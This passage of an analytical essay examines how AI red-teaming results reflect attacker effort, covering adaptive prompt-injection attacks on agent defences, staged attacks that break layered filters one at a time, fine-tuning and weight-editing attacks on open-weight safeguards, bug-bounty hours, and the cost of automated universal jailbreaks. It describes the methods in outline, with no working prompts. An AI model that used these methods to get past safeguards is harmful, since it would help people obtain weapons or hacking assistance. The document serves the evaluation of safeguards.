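| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

Spotlighting's 1% is less impressive given that the same model, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, let through only 5% without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. A company that ran the static attack on GPT-5 Mini would have learned nothing about either defence, because the attack never worked on that model even without one. Running the attack first without a defence would have revealed the problem.

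People also beat both defences, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded on 69%. But the search ran only once on each combination, whereas hundreds of people could try. The best person who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%, so the gap is due more to the number of attackers than to individual skill.

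### When a defence survives the chosen attack

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they believed was most likely to work. If the attack succeeds, how they chose it doesn't matter, because other people can check it without knowing why the team tried it.

The choice matters much more for PIGuard, which stopped 29% of the search attacks on Gemini. PIGuard may be a better filter than the others, or search may have been the wrong attack for it. A reinforcement learning result for PIGuard would help to show which, but the paper doesn't report one. It lists 21 of the 48 possible pairings of an attack with one of the twelve defences. Some of the others weren't feasible, since a gradient attack needs access to a model's internals, but a reader can't tell which ones the team tried and abandoned.

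PIGuard also made the agent much less useful. On Gemini, the agent completed 39% of its legitimate tasks with PIGuard and 74% with no defence. A filter that blocks a lot of ordinary work will block some attacks too, but that can't fully explain PIGuard's results, because Protect AI's filter reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and still let through 90% of attacks.

GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack, and the search succeeded less than half the time when Spotlighting or PIGuard protected it. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would break it too. This is plausible but untested. Most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so longer searches might not help.

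They also left out "plan-then-execute" defences, in which an agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't change the plan. The attacks were guaranteed to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. The team had a reason to leave them out, since they suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. But without them, the twelve defences are not a fair sample of all defences, and their results can't show how often a new one would fail.

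An outside team would struggle to repeat the experiments exactly, because the reinforcement learning attack starts from a private model with no safety training and nobody can look up what the experts believed about each defence. However, the choice of attacks follows a simple pattern. The researchers used the search attack and human competitors against all eight defences tested on AgentDojo, and reinforcement learning against the other four, adding a gradient attack for one of them. They could have written this down as a rule before testing, and others could then have applied it to a new defence. Publishing the failed attacks would also help, because a defence that survives is more convincing if readers know which attacks were tried against it.

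### Dividing a budget among attacks

Researchers who test image classifiers can choose attacks more mechanically with AutoAttack, a standard package that runs the same four attacks on every classifier. Each attack makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. The test is easy to repeat, but testers can't reduce the effort it takes or improve it by putting in more.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, divide a budget of queries among a larger pool of attacks. They first run every attack in the pool at full length on a set of classifiers and record the smallest successful change to each picture. This shows the best result the whole pool can produce. They then build a cheaper combination step by step. At each step, the extra queries go to the attack with the highest

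$$\text{gain per query} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{extra queries}}$$

where the score measures how close the combination comes to that best result.

The same idea could work for the chemistry filter, with the number of requests broken as the score. Suppose the company has records of three attacks on an older version, each tried on the same 100 requests. Templates broke 30 requests with 100 queries, rewriting broke 40 with 200, and translation broke 20 with 100. Templates come first, with 0.3 breaks per query. Templates also broke 25 of the 40 requests that rewriting broke, so rewriting would add only 15 for its 200 queries. If translation also adds 15 with its 100 queries, it comes next, even though it broke the fewest requests on its own.

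Scionis and colleagues tested their attack combinations on 13 defended classifiers that they hadn't used to build them. Under one common measure of how much a picture has changed, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under another measure, they did so on eight with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because more rarely helped, so splitting the budget equally would have wasted much of it.

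People still choose the pool of attacks, and the method can't select one that nobody put in it, so it would not have picked Rehberger's. It also assumes that attacks will work about as well on new targets as they did on old ones, which is a stronger assumption for chatbots that developers patch every few weeks. For pictures, the size of the change is a natural measure of how hard the attacker had to push, but testers of chatbots would have to invent a measure or count broken requests. Still, a company with good records could use the method to divide its queries among known attacks and save its experts' time for new ones. That time is worth saving because FAR.AI's experienced red-teamer found far more jailbreaks than random combinations did.

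### Breaking one layer at a time

Many commercial chatbots now combine a model trained to refuse with filters on requests and answers. An attack that beats a single layer can fail against all of them together, and a tester who tries only such attacks will conclude that the system is strong.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and UK AISI, tested a system of this kind built around the open model Qwen3-14B. In the system's best version, both filters were language models given a few examples of harmful and harmless text. Three standard attacks, which reword a request, disguise it or make random changes to it, succeeded on none of the catastrophic misuse requests in the ClearHarm dataset. The team then attacked the layers separately and combined the results. This staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests, using up to 40 rewordings of each.

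The team had set the filters to reject 15% of harmless requests, which it considers too strict for most real products. The zero success rate of standard attacks was still badly misleading, even though this setting favoured the defence.

Testers who work through the layers one at a time still have to choose an attack for each layer and decide what the attacker can see, though they don't have to guess which attack will beat the whole system. The 71% success rate applies to an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a message. McKenzie and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed this and that an attacker could work it out for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike. An attacker without that information can develop an attack on their own copy of the system and then use it on the target, which succeeded 33% of the time. That result also relied on some extra access,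 because the team saved time by testing its attacks against the target's separate layers before choosing the best one.

Preparing the staged attack took 507 hours on H100 processors, and preparing the transferred one took 15. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about $1,500 and $45. The chemistry graduate could afford only the transferred attack, although someone would also have to write the software. The number of messages is a bigger obstacle to the staged attack. Finding a way past the first filter alone took 20 runs of 1,024 rounds, with 16 requests per round, or more than 300,000 messages. A company that suspends accounts would probably notice long before the attack finished. The transferred attack sends the target only about 40 messages per request, so it is a more realistic threat despite its lower success rate.

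The percentages also depend on which runs the team reports. The team tried four finished versions of the staged attack, and the 71% comes from the best one. That is the right number for an attacker who can try all four and keep the best, but one who runs the whole procedure only once could do noticeably worse. The transferred attack would probably fail against a filter that checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, because the harmful text would reach the filter before the part meant to fool it.

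### When simple attacks are enough

Microsoft's red team, by contrast, reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. The team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared in a picture. The team recommends trying simple techniques first, partly because real attackers are more likely to use them. It notes that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than the odd-looking strings that gradient attacks produce.

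Bullwinkel and colleagues base this on experience. They don't give success rates for simple and sophisticated attacks on the same products, and a team that tries simple attacks first will naturally record many successes with them. But other evidence supports their view. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, ready-made templates needed far less computation than the gradient attack. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable and used one against only a single defence.

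Microsoft's advice is mostly compatible with the case for strong adaptive attackers, because an attack can use a simple idea and still adapt to its target. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the attacks their automated search had written, only familiar disguises, formats and false claims of authority. The search succeeded because it kept adjusting these until one worked.

Simple attacks that don't adapt are a poor guide to how secure a layered system is, as the STACK result shows. The products in Microsoft's sample also predate the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI built for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025. Simple attacks are still a sensible way to start a test, because if they succeed, the company can fix the weakness without paying for anything more elaborate. If they all fail, the testers need to go on to attacks designed for the system.

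Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid wasted effort. Testers should start with the harm they fear and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. They should consider what the model can do, since there is no point sending encoded messages to a small model that can't read them. They should also test the whole product, because the easiest way in may be through a database or other ordinary software. For the chemistry company, that might mean checking whether students can see an answer before the filter has finished processing it.

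### Attackers who can retrain the model

If the company published its chatbot's weights, an attacker could retrain the model, which is called fine-tuning. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the attacker's software adjusts the weights slightly. Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and testers usually report how many steps a safeguard withstands.

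*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, which rehearses retraining attacks while it trains the model to refuse. The paper described TAR as the first method to hold up under the rigorous red-teaming it considered, and claimed resistance to hundreds of retraining steps. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined safeguards of this kind in several case studies and warned against relying on them too much. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that TAR struggled to resist retraining in their tests and damaged the model's general abilities.

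O'Brien and colleagues also compared the largest settings that different studies had used when they tried to retrain dangerous biological knowledge into a model.

| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight smaller studies | 2–1,273 | 1–64 | 8–3,000 |
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
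| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

The number of steps is a poor measure of attacker effort on its own. One of the smaller studies, by Łucki and colleagues, ran for up to 3,000 steps but processed one example at a time, so the model saw at most 3,000 examples. The TAR tests stopped at 500 steps, but with batches of up to 128, the model could have seen 64,000 examples. The table also lists the longest runs, not the number of steps an attack needed to succeed. Some of the runs by Qi and colleagues were much longer than necessary, so we can't conclude from the table that doubling the steps defeated TAR.

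The longest attack in the table, by O'Brien and colleagues, took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which costs around $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The chemistry graduate's $500 would pay for it about five times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A claim that a safeguard resists 500 steps may therefore mean that it resists an attacker who stops after spending a few dollars.

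To defend their models, O'Brien and colleagues left texts related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of such text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. When the team combined retraining with supplied documents, none of its defences held. The 10,000-step result is good evidence that the missing knowledge is hard to put back through retraining, but little evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker who can look it up.

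OpenAI assumed a far richer attacker before it released its open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, at least ten thousand times the cost of the $100 attack. They first retrained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts.

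The retrained model remained weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The team didn't retrain the other open models it used for comparison. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, this underestimates what a determined attacker could get from those models, so the tests may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. They also didn't publish the number of steps or examples, which makes it hard for others to apply the same test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies no other leading open model whose developer reported tests of hostile retraining before release.

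Testers can let a program choose some of the settings. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open models and ran an automatic search through 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. The attacks could push every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The 10% limit is a judgement, but some limit is necessary. Without one, the search made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but lowered its score on the general test from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been useless to an attacker.

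The same study shows how much a defence's measured success can depend on the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues ran a weakened attack with at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Against it, a defence called Booster, after some tuning, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82. The weak attack might represent a customer who slips a few harmful examples past a company's paid retraining service, but not someone who has downloaded the weights and so has no reason to stop at 64 steps or to include harmless examples.

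An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another safeguard, SEAM, which is meant to ruin a model's general abilities if someone retrains it for harm. One of their attacks edits the weights directly to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, and another writes the start of the model's answer. Both were already well known. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the editing attack raised the share of requests that got past SEAM from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the benchmark. TAR did better, but its results are less clear because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what should be the same attack on one benchmark.

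These results are for an attacker who makes 96 differently edited copies of the model and succeeds if any of them answers. Kuo and colleagues also tested fewer copies. On one benchmark, a single copy answered 4% of the requests that SEAM protected when its settings were chosen at random, and 84% when they first tried the settings on other requests and kept the best.

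## Human red teams as stand-ins for real attackers

Anyone with a model's weights and enough processors can rerun a retraining attack, but tests of a hosted chatbot's filters depend much more on who does the testing. Suppose the chemistry company's red team spends its forty hours without getting past the filter. The company can conclude that the graduate would fail too only if the testers have at least as much skill, money and equipment as the graduate, know as much about the filter, are as motivated, and can do anything the graduate could do, including breaking the law.

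If the testers are more skilled or better informed than the graduate, their failure is good evidence that the graduate would fail too, but the time they take to succeed is a poor estimate of how long the graduate would need.

### What testers measure and what they assume

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) documents one of Anthropic's tests unusually well. The company was testing a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs, trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It ran a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find) through the platform HackerOne.

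| Condition | What Anthropic recorded | What it had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Applicants' own descriptions of their experience, and a score for their written answers | How testers compare with people who want a weapon |
| Time and resources | Hours, estimated from usage logs and a survey | How long a real attacker would keep going, and with what help |
| Information | What it told testers about the system, and the feedback it gave them | How much longer they would have needed without it |
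| Incentives | The rewards it offered and paid | Whether a reward produces as much effort as a real attacker's motive |
| Freedom to break rules | That it chose testers partly for their ethical judgement | What attackers gain from crime, and lose to suspensions and arrests |

The hours are the best measured of these, but they are still uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the programme into fixed blocks of time, counted every block in which a person sent a query, and set the block length so that the totals matched the hours reported by 69 participants. The participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

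Skill is much harder to establish. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, graded most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics on a five-point scale. Only 183 people became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. None of this shows how the participants compare with real attackers. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues likewise relies on a claim that its red team is more competent than novices.

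Developers could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. A developer could give feedback to half its testers and withhold it from the rest, then compare how long each half needs. It could also set novices and experts to work on the same filter. Either experiment would give a rough conversion rate between a tester's hours and those of a less skilled or less informed attacker. Motive is harder to study because researchers can't ethically recruit people who want to make a weapon.

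### One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours

In the bounty programme, testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When answers had to match that model's detail, no submission succeeded on more than five. But the prototype they attacked was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

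One submission seemed to answer every question, but it exploited a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how well the classifier worked, so they reasonably don't count this as a classifier failure. But an attacker would exploit either kind of flaw, so an estimate of how long the whole product would withstand attack should count it.

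Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, an estimated 3,700 hours of work. The post's chart also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

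Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and two not universal. It called the fourth borderline, partly because the participant who found it had to supply parts of the last answer. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

The 3,700 hours spent by all participants is too high an estimate of the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The winning entry came from a team of two, and the challenge lasted seven days, so even if neither of them slept, they spent at most 336 hours between them, less than a tenth of the total. Their own time would be too low an estimate, because they were the fastest of several hundred people and may have been lucky.

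The challenge also differed from a real attack in two ways that made the participants' task easier, though nobody measured by how much. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a method that worked at the start kept working. Outside a contest, it could have updated the classifiers and investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

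### Why adding up hours is misleading

Adding up hours gives a novice's hour the same weight as a specialist's. The 339 participants in the public challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of about 11 hours each. If only ten of them had a realistic chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and those ten spent the average time, they contributed only about 110 of those hours. Skilled participants may well have stayed longer than average, which would raise that figure, but the published total doesn't show whether they did.

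Participants also repeat each other's work. If 100 people each spend their first five hours on the same well-known tricks, they add 500 hours to the total, although one person could have tried the same tricks in five. Repetition is somewhat useful, but much less so than a new idea. Most submissions to the bounty programme used some kind of rewording to make harmful questions look harmless. A crowd is most useful when its members think differently from each other. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, hundreds of people together broke combinations that the best individual did not.

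Rewards affect how long people continue. Let $R$ be the reward, $w$ what a tester could earn per hour elsewhere, and $T$ the number of hours the tester expects to need. Someone who works only for money will take part if

$$\frac{R}{T} > w, \quad\text{or}\quad T < \frac{R}{w}$$

The bounty programme's top reward is $15,000, so a specialist who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere will look for a jailbreak only if they expect to find it in less than 150 hours. If they expect it to take 1,000 hours, they won't start, and the programme will report no universal jailbreak even though one exists. The limit is lower when only the first finder gets paid, because someone else may find it first.

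Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the bounty programme, or about $20 per estimated hour. That isn't much for an expert, although some people also take part for fun or reputation. The public challenge opened without a prize. Anthropic announced awards of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and the successes came three to four days later. The money may have attracted better people, or the work may have taken most of a week regardless. There was no comparison group without prizes, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

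A reward can also misdirect effort. The bounty programme paid for any answer with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, as scored against a list of expected facts. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring submissions mostly exploited the scoring, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention many of the right terms. A high score doesn't help a real attacker if the answer is useless. Sharma and colleagues also point out that testers had no reason to look for anything stronger, since half the usual detail was enough to be paid.

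Total hours are a reasonable description of what one crowd achieved under one set of conditions, and they are useful to a company that expects a similar crowd to attack its product. But the company can't convert them into the time one person needs without knowing who did the work and what they tried.

### Hours in later tests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the next version of Anthropic's system. This is fewer hours than the prototype withstood, but that doesn't make the newer system weaker. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this is a better result for a usable product than the prototype's. Red-teamers from HackerOne, UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI tested various versions. An hour of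 testing by a specialist institute may be very different from an hour by a bounty hunter, which is another reason not to rank the systems by total hours.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours in an external bounty programme, again without a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a researcher claimed to have broken the model. As Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a successful attack. A developer with a stricter definition can truthfully report many more hours without a jailbreak.

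OpenAI's 2026 system cards put more emphasis on computation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports more than 700,000 processor-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. The best attack found this way solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private red teams also tested the system over more than a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they found.

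By contrast, UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. These often took only hours to develop and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The safeguards changed between rounds, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and machines. Still, a reader who saw only the 700,000 processor-hours would have greatly overestimated the safeguards. UK AISI also expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

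The institute's testers had information that an outsider lacks. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and whether its classifiers had flagged each message. Such partial access to a system's internals, called grey-box access, helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so the hours they spend are a poor estimate of how long an ordinary user would need.

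Even processor-hours are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports about 200,000 for one portion of the automated testing, less than a third of the July figure. But that counts only computation by the model under attack, and OpenAI had more efficient attackers by then. The real effort could have been larger or smaller than in July.

Four private teams with grey-box access tested Astra too, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to do things the policies forbid without making it much worse at them. This null result is stronger than one from testers who could see only the chatbot's replies. But in its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it then worked to block them. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether those jailbreaks would have met the criteria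 it set for the outside teams.

### How long UK AISI's experts need

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find one universal jailbreak, which avoids adding up the hours of a varied group of people. To count as universal in its tests, a jailbreak must reliably get forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. When the institute published its trends report, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

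| System tested | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| One model in a December 2025 talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours |

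The 2025 times come from UK AISI and from Davies's talk summarising its testing. The Decoder reported the six-hour time for GPT-5.5 and noted that OpenAI later updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

The clearest evidence of a trend is the roughly fortyfold increase from the first row to the second, which is probably too large to be luck. If both models were equally hard to break and every hour of searching had the same chance of success, the second search would take at least forty times as long as the first in only about one in 41 pairs of tests. The smaller differences between five, six and seven hours in the table could easily be chance. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours on average, again with the same chance of success every hour, a tester has a 10% chance of finding one within 45 minutes and a 10% chance of needing more than 16 hours.

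The increase also didn't happen everywhere. The model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse took ten minutes for other harmful content, because developers had concentrated their defences on biology. Davies estimated that models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, and attributed the progress to the work companies put into their safeguards. The 2026 hacking results therefore can't extend the 2025 biology trend, but they show that experts still needed only hours in a domain where OpenAI said it had its strongest safeguards yet.

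Testers also improve with practice. OpenAI says its long-standing red teams build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, and the same is presumably true of UK AISI. If its experts become twice as fast and still need six hours, the safeguards have become about twice as hard to break, but the published time hasn't changed. The institute could correct for this by having its current team attack an old system again, as long as the team had forgotten the earlier solution or agreed not to use it.

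### A $330 attack and the months behind it

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that needed no person to guide each attempt. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against two of the best-defended commercial systems.

| Target | Query fees | Queries |
|---|---|---|
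| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $330 | 660,000 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | $210 | 800,000 |

The attack used only whether the system had blocked a message, which is less information than OpenAI's grey-box testers had. Other conditions favoured the attacker. Specialists spent months researching the method, and the team used a separate jailbreak, found by people, to get past the models' own refusals. The team also ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been closed after so many blocked messages.

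Account bans could matter far more to an attacker than query fees. Suppose a company blocks half of the 660,000 queries and closes an account after 50 blocked messages. The attacker would go through 6,600 accounts. At $5 to open each one under a false name, they would cost $33,000, a hundred times the query fees, and the company would have 6,600 chances to notice a pattern. The blocking rate, ban threshold and account price are invented, but the published $330 doesn't include any cost of this kind.

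The result may mean that the safeguard was weaker than the thousands of hours had suggested. In the public challenge, hundreds of people found a single universal jailbreak in a week. A program then found one for less than the price of a day's expert work, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met its bounty programme's standard. Davies and colleagues warn that weak automated attacks can give defenders false confidence. Human testers who stop before they find anything can do the same. More hours from similar people might never have exposed this weakness, because the attack needed more than twice as many queries as the whole public challenge had chats.

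Davies and colleagues also give reasons for a more favourable reading. Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled people, who may have fewer queries, spend less time on an attack and struggle to build a tool like this one. A safeguard may be working as intended if only a government institute's specialists can break it, after months of work and with no risk of suspension. The $330 and the 3,700 hours also cannot be fairly compared directly, since the challenge took place in February 2025 and the attack targeted the classifiers in use that November.

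Both readings are consistent with the evidence because they answer different questions. The first is right that the classifiers had a weakness that human testing had mostly missed. The second is plausible for a novice working alone, but nobody tested it by giving novices the same task. The second reading also assumes that the attack stays difficult to carry out. The institute withheld some details to limit the attack's spread, but if someone else released a finished tool, the defence would depend mainly on spotting and closing attackers' accounts, which this test left out.

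The chemistry company's verdict would depend on whether it limited the graduate's money or time. The $330 in fees is within the graduate's $500, but months of development far exceed the forty hours. If the graduate could download a finished tool, the attack would fit both limits, and the company would need to know how many of those 660,000 queries an ordinary account could send before somebody closed it.

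## Putting a price on a successful attack

The $330 in query fees is easy to compare with the graduate's $500 because both are in dollars. If the chemistry company knew what it costs to break its filter, it could compare that price with any attacker's budget. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published such prices for four commercial models, and they differed more than a hundredfold. These prices depend on several assumptions about the attacker, some of which matter much more than others.

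### A search through combinations

FAR.AI's toolkit has 67 techniques. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as the invented handbook with a gap to fill. Another 21 support the request, for instance by giving the model a persona or claiming official authority. Seventeen change the form of the text by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are follow-up messages written in advance. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, each with one core strategy, any number of supporting techniques, at most one change of form and sometimes a follow-up.

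A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. Both pools covered the 23 core strategies about equally. The team also assembled 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests state a harmful purpose openly, and half ask only for dangerous technical details.

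Trying every combination on every request and model would have taken more than two million tests. The team therefore dropped weak combinations early, judging each model and domain separately:

1. Every combination faced eight requests and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests and had to succeed on at least 54, which is 75%.

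| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average price with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These totals understate the expert's advantage, because the expert's pool was half the size. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%.

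The early stages probably rejected few good jailbreaks. One that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage. The automated judge is a bigger concern, because it missed 23.6% of the successes that people had confirmed. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 55, barely above the pass mark. At the judge's miss rate in biology, one third, the same jailbreak would score 48 and fail.

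The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology on the four models in the table is less certain than it looks, though strong defences probably explain most of it. When the team sent the technical biology requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked 81% of them on Grok 4.5 and 97% on Gemini before the model could answer. They blocked none of the technical hacking requests to either model.

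Some models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. The team put each of the 180 technical requests to each model ten times in plain words. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

### What the expert added

An expert could do better than random search by finding new weaknesses or by exploiting the same ones more often. To see which had happened, Timm and colleagues took the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain and compared the average success rates of the two kinds of search. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both searches put the ten pairings in the same order:

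$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairings and $d$ is the difference between a pairing's two ranks. The correlation was 0.93. It would be 0.94 if first and second place swapped, third and fourth swapped, and so on down the list, making every $d$ equal to 1. The two orders were therefore almost the same, and the team concluded that guidance had made attacks on the same weak points more effective.

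That reading is reasonable, but this experiment had little chance of showing anything else. The expert had to use the same 67 techniques and give each core strategy an equal share, and so couldn't try a new kind of attack. The correlation also compares whole domains, and two searches could find the same domain weak for different reasons. An expert free to invent techniques might have found other weaknesses.

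In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, attributes much of the expert's advantage to common sense. The expert avoids combining two techniques that do the same job and prefers ones that have worked before. Small advantages add up, so three techniques that each raise the success rate by 20% would together raise it by 73% if the gains multiply. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

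The study gives no dollar price for the expert's search, so all its published prices are for random search.

### The parts of the price

The $58 and $278 are the total cost of the random search on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages imply that the search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Chance alone makes the averages uncertain. On Gemini, the search found 18 jailbreaks in 1,000 combinations, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.8%, which would put the average between about $180 and $440.

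An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated a second price, for someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{price} = c \times m \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

where $c$ is the cost of one test, $m$ is the average number of tests per combination, $V$ is the number of combinations in the pool, $W$ is roughly how many of them work, and $R$ is a correction for near-duplicates.

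The number of tests, $m$, depends on how the attacker searches. The study's "smart" attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The survivors get 103 tests in total. If a share $s$ of the combinations survive, then

$$m = 8 + 95s$$

The team chose 103 requests using a standard calculation for distinguishing a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. This check is stricter than FAR.AI's last stage, which used 72.

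The formula for $W$ gives partial credit to combinations near the cut-off. One that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests counts as about a third of a jailbreak, while one that succeeded on 80% counts as almost a whole one.

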